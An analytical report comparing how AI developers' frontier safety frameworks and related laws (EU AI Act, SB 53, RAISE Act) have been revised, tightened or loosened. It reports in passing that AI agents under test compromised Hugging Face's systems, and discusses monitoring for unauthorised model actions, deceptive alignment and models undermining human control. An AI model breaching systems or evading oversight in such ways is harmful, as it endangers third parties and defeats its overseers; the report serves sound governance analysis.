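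Mowshowitz was unconvinced. The beta's "critical" level described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and he doubted that society could prepare for that. Such harm might also be impossible to undo, since the model could persuade the people who would have to stop it. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the removal was right but was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. OpenAI's reasons justify not testing every release for persuasion, but they don't explain why it dropped the subject altogether instead of moving it, as it did nuclear weapons, to a list of "research categories" that it studies without setting thresholds.

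Under the five criteria, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (nobody could cause the harm with the tools of 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI took the criteria partly from Meta's framework and said they would help it concentrate on dangers that need preparation in advance. The weak point is "measurable", because people often can't measure a new danger well until it is close. OpenAI moved self-replication to the research list, saying its threat models were not mature enough. Mowshowitz objected that a new benchmark had just shown models coming close to that ability.

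He also regretted that OpenAI had dropped "unknown unknowns", the beta's category for dangers nobody had identified yet. Stein-Perlman replied, in effect, that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. If OpenAI did ignore it, removing it loosened the text without changing the company's conduct.

OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its work. This is only partly true, because the beta barred the release of any model that scored above "medium" with its safeguards on. OpenAI now calls that way of judging safeguards flawed. According to Stein-Perlman, the flaw is that a safeguarded model usually refuses direct requests, so it gets a low risk score even if a jailbreak would get past the refusal. Under version 2, OpenAI instead assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

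The new test addresses a better question than the fixed score it replaced, but its answer is vaguer. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI never says how much assurance would be enough, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Mowshowitz called the change a large retreat, but granted that in practice both versions dealt with high risk by adding safeguards. Outsiders could at least check the fixed score, even if it measured the wrong thing.

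The new threshold for automated AI research is easier to judge. The beta's "critical" level included a model that could do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for training. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research scientist or a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations of models would pass before OpenAI could confirm that the speed-up had lasted. Anthropic declared that its own research threshold had been met when the expected speed-up was twofold.

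The beta promised that qualified third parties would audit the evaluations. Version 2 calls for outside testing if OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and that good testers are available. Stein-Perlman called this "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had not kept the original promise.

### The clause on rivals

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

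To make an adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor's release has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information that supports this claim. OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's change, because Anthropic gave up its unilateral pledge before any comparable situation had arisen.

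Stein-Perlman, who is otherwise harsh about the framework, approved of this clause. Announcing lower safeguards is better than lowering them quietly, and the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its protections are inadequate. But he didn't trust the company to stay more protective than the rival. That minimum is also low, because a company can be more protective than a reckless competitor without being very protective.

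Another passage allows competitors' behaviour to affect ordinary release decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight the group gave this risk. Under either passage, the safeguards required for a model can change without a revision to the framework, so a count of versions would miss these changes.

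OpenAI did not cite the clause when it explained in September 2026 why it considered its first Critical model safe to release.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened security requirements and let the rest continue.

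OpenAI had already slowed down for a different reason. Earlier that summer, AI agents it was testing had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its research systems. It did so because of the incident, not because a model had reached a capability threshold.

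On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would "evolve" the document. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. Constantin wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that most of the framework dated from December 2023. That understates the 2025 rewrite, although one half of the Critical threshold for cyberattacks is worded exactly as it was in the 2023 beta.

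OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to give a date for general availability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

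The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

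Whether this amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. Under the beta, the same half of the threshold required exploits "across all software projects", which hardly any evidence could establish. Astra might still have qualified under the other half, which covers novel attacks that a model plans and carries out from a high-level goal. But OpenAI's summary of its finding closely follows the wording of the revised half. The new wording probably made the designation easier to reach, although the changelog didn't mention it and Mowshowitz had described the cyber thresholds as essentially unchanged in 2025.

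### Did OpenAI follow version 2?

Under version 2, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The safeguards must then sufficiently minimise the risk during development as well as after release. In 2025 OpenAI had written standards only for the High level, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

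That update did not happen. It was expected, not promised, so OpenAI broke no rule by missing it, but the company then had to apply the strictest part of its framework when the relevant standard had not been filled in.

OpenAI arguably obeyed the halt clause anyway. On 7 August it had found only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. By the time it confirmed the level on 1 September, it had set stricter requirements for isolating models, restricting their network access and monitoring them. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to put the new standards in the framework, so a blog post could count as specifying them.

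The opposing argument starts from the dates. Version 2 calls for extra safeguards and "extreme caution" when a model has reached or is *forecast* to reach the Critical level, so this applied to Astra from 7 August at the latest. Development continued on a smaller scale throughout, and on 18 August OpenAI said it had only started to implement some of its security requirements. It also restarted the largest run before it confirmed the designation. Because OpenAI decides when a model has reached a threshold, it could finish its safeguards before making that finding, and the duty to halt would never apply.

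The published standard is hard to check as well. OpenAI said its safeguards had to protect against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It didn't publish the minimum refusal rate for release.

On balance, OpenAI followed version 2 in deciding to release Astra, but partly departed from it in deciding what development could continue. It stopped only the work it considered unsafe, instead of halting all development. This may well be the better rule, since some of the continuing work tested the safeguards. The beta had expressly exempted "safety-enhancing development" from its limits, and OpenAI could have restored that exemption to the Critical entries in version 2 with a one-line revision.

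The beta also contained a worked example of almost this situation, in which OpenAI forecasts "critical" cyber risk six months ahead, stops training the model until the mitigations are ready, and has a third party validate them if it can find a qualified one. In August 2026 OpenAI had a few days of results to work from, but it did promise outside testing. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list alignment evaluations of the model by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation.

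### New rules in blog posts

Version 2 still contains the sentence "We do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability". By OpenAI's own account, that has been untrue since 1 September at the latest.

Since August, OpenAI has also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning, and of all evaluations in which a model uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 2 of the framework lists this kind of monitoring only as an example of a safeguard the company might choose. Automated detectors check every token (a short piece of text) that the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

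These rules fill a gap. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved in the Hugging Face incident because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. It is unclear whether that breached version 2. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, that version requires protection against unauthorised actions during "large-scale internal deployment", and a test run may not count as deployment.

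The people who carry out the framework have changed too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that research leaders for each area report to its head of safety. The beta gave the Preparedness team specific duties, including a monthly report to the leadership and the board. Version 2 assigns the team no duties by name, so OpenAI could make either arrangement without revising the framework.

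On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which may be version 3 of the Preparedness Framework. On 18 November it described its safeguards from research to release in another post, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

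Most of these changes would count as tightening if they were in the framework. Because they are outside it, they have no version number or changelog, and OpenAI can relax them without following even its light revision procedure. A low revision rate is therefore poor evidence that a company's rules are stable. If the posts of 7 and 18 August counted as revisions, OpenAI's total would rise from one to three, and its rate to about 1.0 a year. Counting Anthropic's two Roadmap updates as well would give Anthropic ten revisions, or 3.1 a year, and reduce the gap between the companies' rates from about sevenfold to threefold.

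## Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times since May 2024. The list of versions on its website ends with version 3.1, and no later version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

| Version | Published | Days since previous version | Size | Direction | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | – | – | – |
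| 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | 263 | Major | Mostly tightening | Recommended security levels; section on deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | 22 Sept 2025 | 230 | Major | Mostly tightening | Threshold for harmful manipulation; review of large internal deployments |
| 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | 207 | Major | Mixed, mostly tightening | Lower tier of thresholds; higher security standard |

Google DeepMind's intervals vary much less than Anthropic's, which range from 27 to 392 days. Each completed interval was shorter than the one before, but the current one, at 232 days, is already longer than the last. If Google DeepMind kept to its average of 233 days, it would publish its next version on 6 December 2026.

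Google DeepMind has revised its framework an average of 1.2 times a year, about half Anthropic's rate and more than three times OpenAI's. If only major revisions count, Google DeepMind ranks first, with 1.2 a year against Anthropic's 0.6. It would still rank first, with 0.8, if version 3.1 counted as minor. These gaps are due to only one or two revisions, so the gaps are weak evidence about the companies.

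In its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind promises to review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework or the company's compliance with it has become inadequate. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review any new version. Google doesn't name these bodies, so it is unclear whether its board has to approve changes, as Anthropic's does.

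### Thresholds added and narrowed

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, with levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

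Version 2.0 came out shortly before the next summit, in Paris. The companies that signed at Seoul had promised to publish their frameworks by then. Google DeepMind (2025) added procedures for detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own, and recommended how well the company should protect the weights of models at each threshold.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3.0, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework, though both companies had access to much the same public research. Google DeepMind still describes its manipulation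 threshold as exploratory.

Version 3.0 also extended the use of safety cases, which are documented arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. Google DeepMind already reviewed them before releasing a model that had reached a threshold. It now required them for large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, since such models could do damage even if they were never released.

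Flynn and colleagues also wrote that version 3.0 "sharpened" the definitions of the thresholds to pick out the threats that deserve the most rigorous treatment. This change is harder to classify, because sharper definitions are clearer but fewer models may meet them. Autonomy, one of the four original domains, is missing from METR's December 2025 list of version 3.0's domains, although the sections on misalignment cover part of the same danger.

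### A major revision numbered 3.1

In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a second tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches one of these levels must undergo a risk assessment and have safeguards in proportion to the danger. One of the two new levels concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other concerns models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google can't rule out that they would undermine human control.

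Google DeepMind also raised the security it recommends for models at the misuse thresholds. Earlier versions used the second of RAND's five security levels. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. Its measures include background checks, dedicated teams that look for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had reduced the protection against insiders in its own framework.

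Version 3.1 weakened some of Google DeepMind's provisions on misalignment and strengthened others. In version 3.0, misalignment had its own critical levels, based on whether a model could reason deceptively. In version 3.1, the company merged misalignment with machine learning research, and deceptive ability now appears only in the lower tier. Models in that tier don't need a safety case, and the company recommends no particular security level for them. It listed the merger in the changelog but not the move to a lower tier. However, it replaced what it had called an exploratory approach with periodic risk assessments that also cover internal use.

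*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by an analyst at GovAI, calls the revision a meaningful improvement, mainly because of the new tier and the stronger security, but questions the wording. The lower and upper thresholds for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google doesn't explain the difference. The threshold for stealth is vaguer still, and the analyst thinks it is arguably the most important new one to get right.

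Version 3.1 is a major revision despite its minor version number, because it has a new tier with its own duties, a merged risk domain and a reorganised assessment process. Google DeepMind announced it quietly, and the GovAI analyst points out that it was the only update without a press release. The company did edit its September 2025 blog post on the day it published version 3.1. It added two sentences about the new tier and the fuller description of its risk management, but didn't mention the higher security standard there.

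Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind appears not to have published a separate compliance framework. Changes it makes for legal reasons therefore go into its main framework and raise its revision count, while similar changes at the other two companies may not.

### What Google can change without a revision

Some of the requirements in version 3.1 depend on what other developers do. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google must either apply the recommended security or judge that its existing security is adequate. It may make that judgement because other companies protect similar models no better. When deciding if a public release is safe enough, it may also consider whether comparable models with weaker safeguards are already available. For a model that can fully automate AI research, Google recommends security at roughly RAND's fourth level but adds that this "must be taken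 on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

Version 3.1 doesn't require Google to announce a decision to apply less security than it recommends, so Google could do this without revising the framework or telling anyone. OpenAI, by contrast, must make an announcement when it invokes its clause on rivals.

Vague thresholds have a similar effect. A model reaches Google's first threshold for machine learning research when its use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Because "substantially" allows almost any answer, Google can settle questions of interpretation case by case, whereas Anthropic had to reword its more specific threshold twice in 2026.

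The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade AI companies, reports that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In December 2025, METR had listed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework among those with conditions for halting development. Version 3.1 sets conditions for Google to continue developing a model, but doesn't explicitly require it to stop if it can't meet them.

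Google's changelog is little help in tracing how this happened. It lists additions and reorganisations for version 3.1 and gives only dates for earlier versions, so readers have to compare the texts themselves to find out what the company removed.

### Nine other frameworks

All nine of the other developers had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR (2025), although xAI's was still a draft.

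| Developer | First version | Revisions and successor documents | Ever revised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 Feb 2025 | Version 1.1, July 2025; version 2, under a new name, 8 Apr 2026 | Yes, twice |
| xAI | 20 Aug 2025, after a draft | 30 Dec 2025, under a new name; 30 June 2026 | Yes, twice |
| Microsoft | Feb 2025 | Feb 2026 | Yes, once |
| Amazon | Feb 2025 | None known | Apparently not |
| Cohere | Feb 2025 | None known by Dec 2025 | Not by Dec 2025 |
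| G42 | Feb 2025 | None known by Dec 2025 | Not by Dec 2025 |
| NVIDIA | By Mar 2025 | None known by Dec 2025 | Not by Dec 2025 |
| Naver | 2024 | None known by Dec 2025 | Not by Dec 2025 |
| Magic | 2024 | None known by Dec 2025 | Not by Dec 2025 |

The entries for the last five companies are based on METR's December 2025 index, which gives no revision date for any of them. The index also gives none for Meta, which had published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in July 2025, so it may also omit small revisions by other companies.

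Meta's next revision was much larger. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the Frontier AI Framework. The new framework is labelled version 2, but a search only for new editions under the old name would miss it. Meta added loss of control to the risks it assesses and promised to publish reports with its test results, its reasons for deploying a model and the limitations it is still working on. Meta published the first report, on the model Muse Spark, with the new framework.

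These additions tightened the framework, but the Future of Life Institute's finding about pauses applies to Meta too. In its earlier framework, Meta had promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it couldn't mitigate the risk. Much like Anthropic's revision in February 2026, Meta's increased reporting but weakened the promise to stop.

Microsoft revised its framework after one year. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks the company tracks, but sets no thresholds for either. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test for them.

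Other changes at Microsoft are more substantive. The company must now publish all material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, whereas its earlier promise was vaguer. Its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews each change first. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, with no exception for what competitors do.

In the changelog, Microsoft attributes the revision to the EU code of practice and new laws in California and New York. It also records that it "adjusted" how often it updates the framework and repeats its in-depth model assessments, but doesn't say whether either now happens more or less often. The revision was minor, since it kept the framework's structure, and on balance it made the framework stricter.

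### How many were never revised

Six of the twelve developers have revised their frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. At most six have never done so, and the number is lower if any of the last five companies in the table revised their frameworks in 2026. In December 2025, seven had never done so, because Microsoft hadn't yet published its update.

The twelve developers have made 17 known revisions (18 if xAI's draft counts as a first version), and Anthropic made eight of them. Frameworks have changed quickly at Anthropic and fairly quickly at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which have each averaged between one and two revisions a year. But eight of the twelve developers have revised their frameworks once or, as far as is known, not at all, so it is misleading to say that voluntary frameworks in general change quickly.

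Some of the unrevised frameworks were still young. Cohere's and G42's were about ten months old in December 2025, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had revised its framework at that age. Magic's and Naver's were older. Amazon's framework appears to have gone 22 months without a change, longer than any of these. Amazon calls its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* a "living document" that it will update as models and evaluation methods advance. Both have advanced a great deal since February 2025, so the lack of a revision looks more like neglect than stability, unless Amazon wrote the text so generally that it still fits.

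Meta, xAI and Microsoft have revised their frameworks five times between them, and four of those revisions came in the six months from 30 December 2025. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Microsoft cites the new laws directly. xAI wrote its December text to comply with California's law and took some of the terms in its June text from the EU code. Meta gave a different reason, that more advanced models require a more advanced approach to safety.

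Outside the three largest developers, companies mostly left their frameworks unchanged until governments began to regulate them. Much of the later revision was not voluntary, although each company chose its own wording.

### Comparing two copies of xAI's framework

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, publishes its framework without version numbers or a changelog. The December text, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and its replacement, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), have the same title. The new one has an effective date, but nothing in it indicates what xAI changed. To find out, a reader has to put the two side by side.

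Both versions of xAI's framework are fairly easy to find because xAI saved each as a separate file with the date in its name. If a company overwrites the old file, the reader needs a copy from a web archive. The next step is to match the passages on each subject and then search the new text for anything that seems to be missing, since the company may only have moved it. For example, the December text refers repeatedly to MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, but the June text doesn't mention it.

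| Subject | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure | Loosening |
| Dishonesty on MASK | Must be below 1 in 2 | No figure | Loosening |
| Tests for dangerous knowledge | Four named benchmarks | "Public and internal benchmarks" | Loosening |
| Steps towards a biological or chemical weapon | List of those that xAI's filters block | No list | Loosening |
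| Harmful manipulation | Not a separate risk | One of four main risks | Tightening |
| Cyberattacks | Mainly a basic policy of refusal | Dedicated tests, filters and monitoring | Tightening |
| Theft of model weights | Protection against "a motivated non-state actor" | Security goal that includes insiders and state-sponsored attackers | Tightening |

The two numerical limits were xAI's conditions for deploying a model. They weren't demanding, as a model could give dishonest answers to 49 percent of the MASK questions and still pass. But MASK is public, so outsiders with access to Grok could have checked that limit. The June text covers more risks and requires xAI to find a model's risks acceptable before it proceeds. Outsiders have less to check, though, because xAI hasn't published the "risk tiers" that the text refers to for making that decision.

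Published assessments do not yet reflect xAI's new text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but criticised the company for not explaining what would happen if a model exceeded them. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its next edition on 3 June 2026, 27 days before the new text took effect, so its sharp downgrade of xAI in that edition can't be a response to the missing thresholds.

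A new title can also mislead. xAI kept its framework's name when it rewrote the text, but had changed the name in the previous revision, when most of the wording and both numerical limits stayed the same. That revision turned the *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, into the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in December. One of the few substantive changes was to the definition of a catastrophe. In August xAI focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted the definition in California's law, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

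Several passages in xAI's June text match Google DeepMind's framework almost word for word. Both companies define harmful manipulation in terms of models "potentially being misused in ways that could reasonably result in large scale harm". They also use nearly the same sentence to explain that their approach may change as they gain experience. When one company adopts another's wording, the two revisions are not independent evidence of what each company has learned from its own models.

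Software can do part of this work. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that saves copies of companies' policy pages and reports changes, detected a change to the page for Meta's framework between 9 and 14 July 2026. Meta had replaced a news link about WhatsApp usernames with one about a data centre in Louisiana. In September ConductAtlas recorded a new version of the page for OpenAI's compliance framework because a "Loading…" message had disappeared. Counting every detected change would have added a revision for each company, although neither had altered a rule. A tool that checks only the web page can also miss real changes if the company replaces a separate file containing the framework without editing the page.

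## Laws on frontier AI and the EU code of practice

Several developers revised their frameworks because of new laws. Legislators have amended two of these laws, the European Union's AI Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, once each. California's Senate Bill 53 appears not to have been amended. The EU's code of practice, which developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, also appears to be unchanged.

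| Instrument | Adopted or signed | Amended | Days until amendment | Amendments per year | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026 | 755 | 0.40 | Mixed, mostly loosening |
| EU code of practice | 10 July 2025 | None known | – | 0 | – |
| SB 53 | 29 Sept 2025 | None known | – | 0 | – |
| RAISE Act | 19 Dec 2025 | 27 Mar 2026 | 98 | 1.04 | Mixed, mostly loosening |

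Each rate covers the period from adoption or signature to 5 December 2026. If the period started when each law took effect, the AI Act's rate would be 0.43 and the RAISE Act would have no rate, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The AI Act's revision rate is slightly higher than that of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (0.34), because both have been revised once and the Act is younger. The Act is now 905 days old. By that age, Anthropic had revised its policy four times, Google DeepMind three times and OpenAI once.

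### One amendment in Brussels and one in New York

The AI Act is the EU's equivalent of a statute, although its official title is "Regulation". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree to amend it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament altered the proposal and passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council agreed two weeks later. The new rules entered into force on 27 July, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls them the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

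The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains 43 numbered amendments to the Act. That is more changes than in any single revision of a company framework, but the Omnibus keeps the Act's structure and most of its duties, so it counts as a minor revision.

The Omnibus mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. For stand-alone systems, the rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect, but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products are delayed by a year, to August 2028. The Omnibus also weakens companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. But it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without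 their consent. It also gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, new powers to inspect companies and fine them over certain AI systems.

The postponement resembles Anthropic's change to its insider-threat footnote in May 2025, since both loosened an obligation shortly before it fell due, but the procedures were very different. The Commission made its proposal eight months ahead, and the legislators took opinions from the European Central Bank, two advisory committees and the EU's data protection authorities. They gave a reason that outsiders could check, namely that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. They also set new fixed dates instead of dropping the duties.

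None of the 43 amendments rewords Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones. These articles are the part of the Act that overlaps with company safety frameworks, and they have not yet been revised.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. She objected that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments replaced a test based on the cost of computing with a revenue threshold of $500 million, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Most of the changes brought the act into line with SB 53, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California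 Makeover* (2026) also lists additions on incident response, ownership disclosures and oversight.

This was a major revision, because it changed which companies the act covers and rewrote their duties to follow California's model. But nobody had yet been required to follow the original text. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a guide for developers dated 2 January 2026, analysed the law as it would read after the amendment, which Hochul signed almost three months later. The amendment completed the original political deal and does not reflect any experience with the law. If it counts as part of the drafting, the RAISE Act's rate falls from 1.04 to zero.

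### Changes that don't need a new law

The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts under a power the Act gives it. It can use this power to change:

- the list of high-risk uses and the conditions under which a listed use is exempt;
- the technical documents, checks and declarations that high-risk systems need;
- the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", currently 10^25 operations, and the criteria for designating other models;
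- the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must provide;
- since July 2026, the categories of AI systems that certification bodies use, and the relief available where product safety law already gives equal protection.

The banned practices, the fines and the safety duties in Article 55 are outside this power, so changing them takes a new law.

A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either of them can extend that period by another three. The period ends early if both confirm that they won't object. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Anthropic twice published a new version of its policy 27 days after the previous one, which is less than a third of the normal objection period.

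California's statute sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. New York's arrangement is more flexible. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and these could change what companies must do without changing the act.

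The European Commission's *Article 112* also sets a schedule for reviewing the AI Act. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must report on the supervision system by 2 August 2028 and on the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and every four years after each date. A separate assessment of enforcement is due by 2 August 2031. The Omnibus came three years before the first full review is due, so the schedule is a weak guide to when the Act will be amended.

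The Act now requires the Commission and a board of member-state representatives to monitor "regularly" whether the code of practice is achieving its objectives, but it sets no interval. The recitals of the code's safety chapter set no date for revising the code either.

### Changing a framework under SB 53

SB 53 applies its framework duties to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates changes to such a company's framework in five steps:

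1. The framework must describe how the company will revisit and update it, including any criteria that trigger an update.
2. The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A review can end without any change. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so the first reviews are due around the end of the year.
3. If the company makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.
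4. The company must comply with its own framework. If it doesn't, the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.
5. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, on pain of the same penalty. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

Failing to publish a required document carries the same maximum. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

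The fourth step makes a company's own text enforceable, but the company can still rewrite it without anyone's approval. The company must justify the change, but the justification doesn't have to meet any standard of quality. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its framework or changing it without explanation, but not for weakening it.

The law also does not define "material". Dropping a category of risk would surely count as material. Anthropic's footnote on insiders is harder to classify, since it changed a few words but excluded a class of attackers from the security standard.

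A penalty of $1 million is small for the companies concerned, only 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for a company with revenue of $500 million. The duty to justify changes may have more effect. A company that published an incomplete changelog, as OpenAI did for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, would now risk a penalty if the document were its framework under SB 53 and the missing changes were material.

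### Changing a framework under the RAISE Act

From 1 January 2027, New York law will also require large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, as Davis Polk explains. The amended act appears to follow California on timing, requiring developers to review the framework every year and to publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill the legislature originally passed.

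The larger difference is who enforces the law. The Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It could perhaps use its rulemaking power to specify which modifications are material, which California leaves to the Attorney General and the courts.

Both state laws could stop applying without being amended. The White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws when Hochul signed the changes, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

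### Changing a framework under the EU code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how signatories will do this. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the member-state board judged the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*).

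A signatory's framework must estimate when the company will have a model above the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The company must keep these estimates up to date, so a signatory that never revised its framework would eventually break the code. SB 53, by contrast, allows a company to review its framework every year without changing it.

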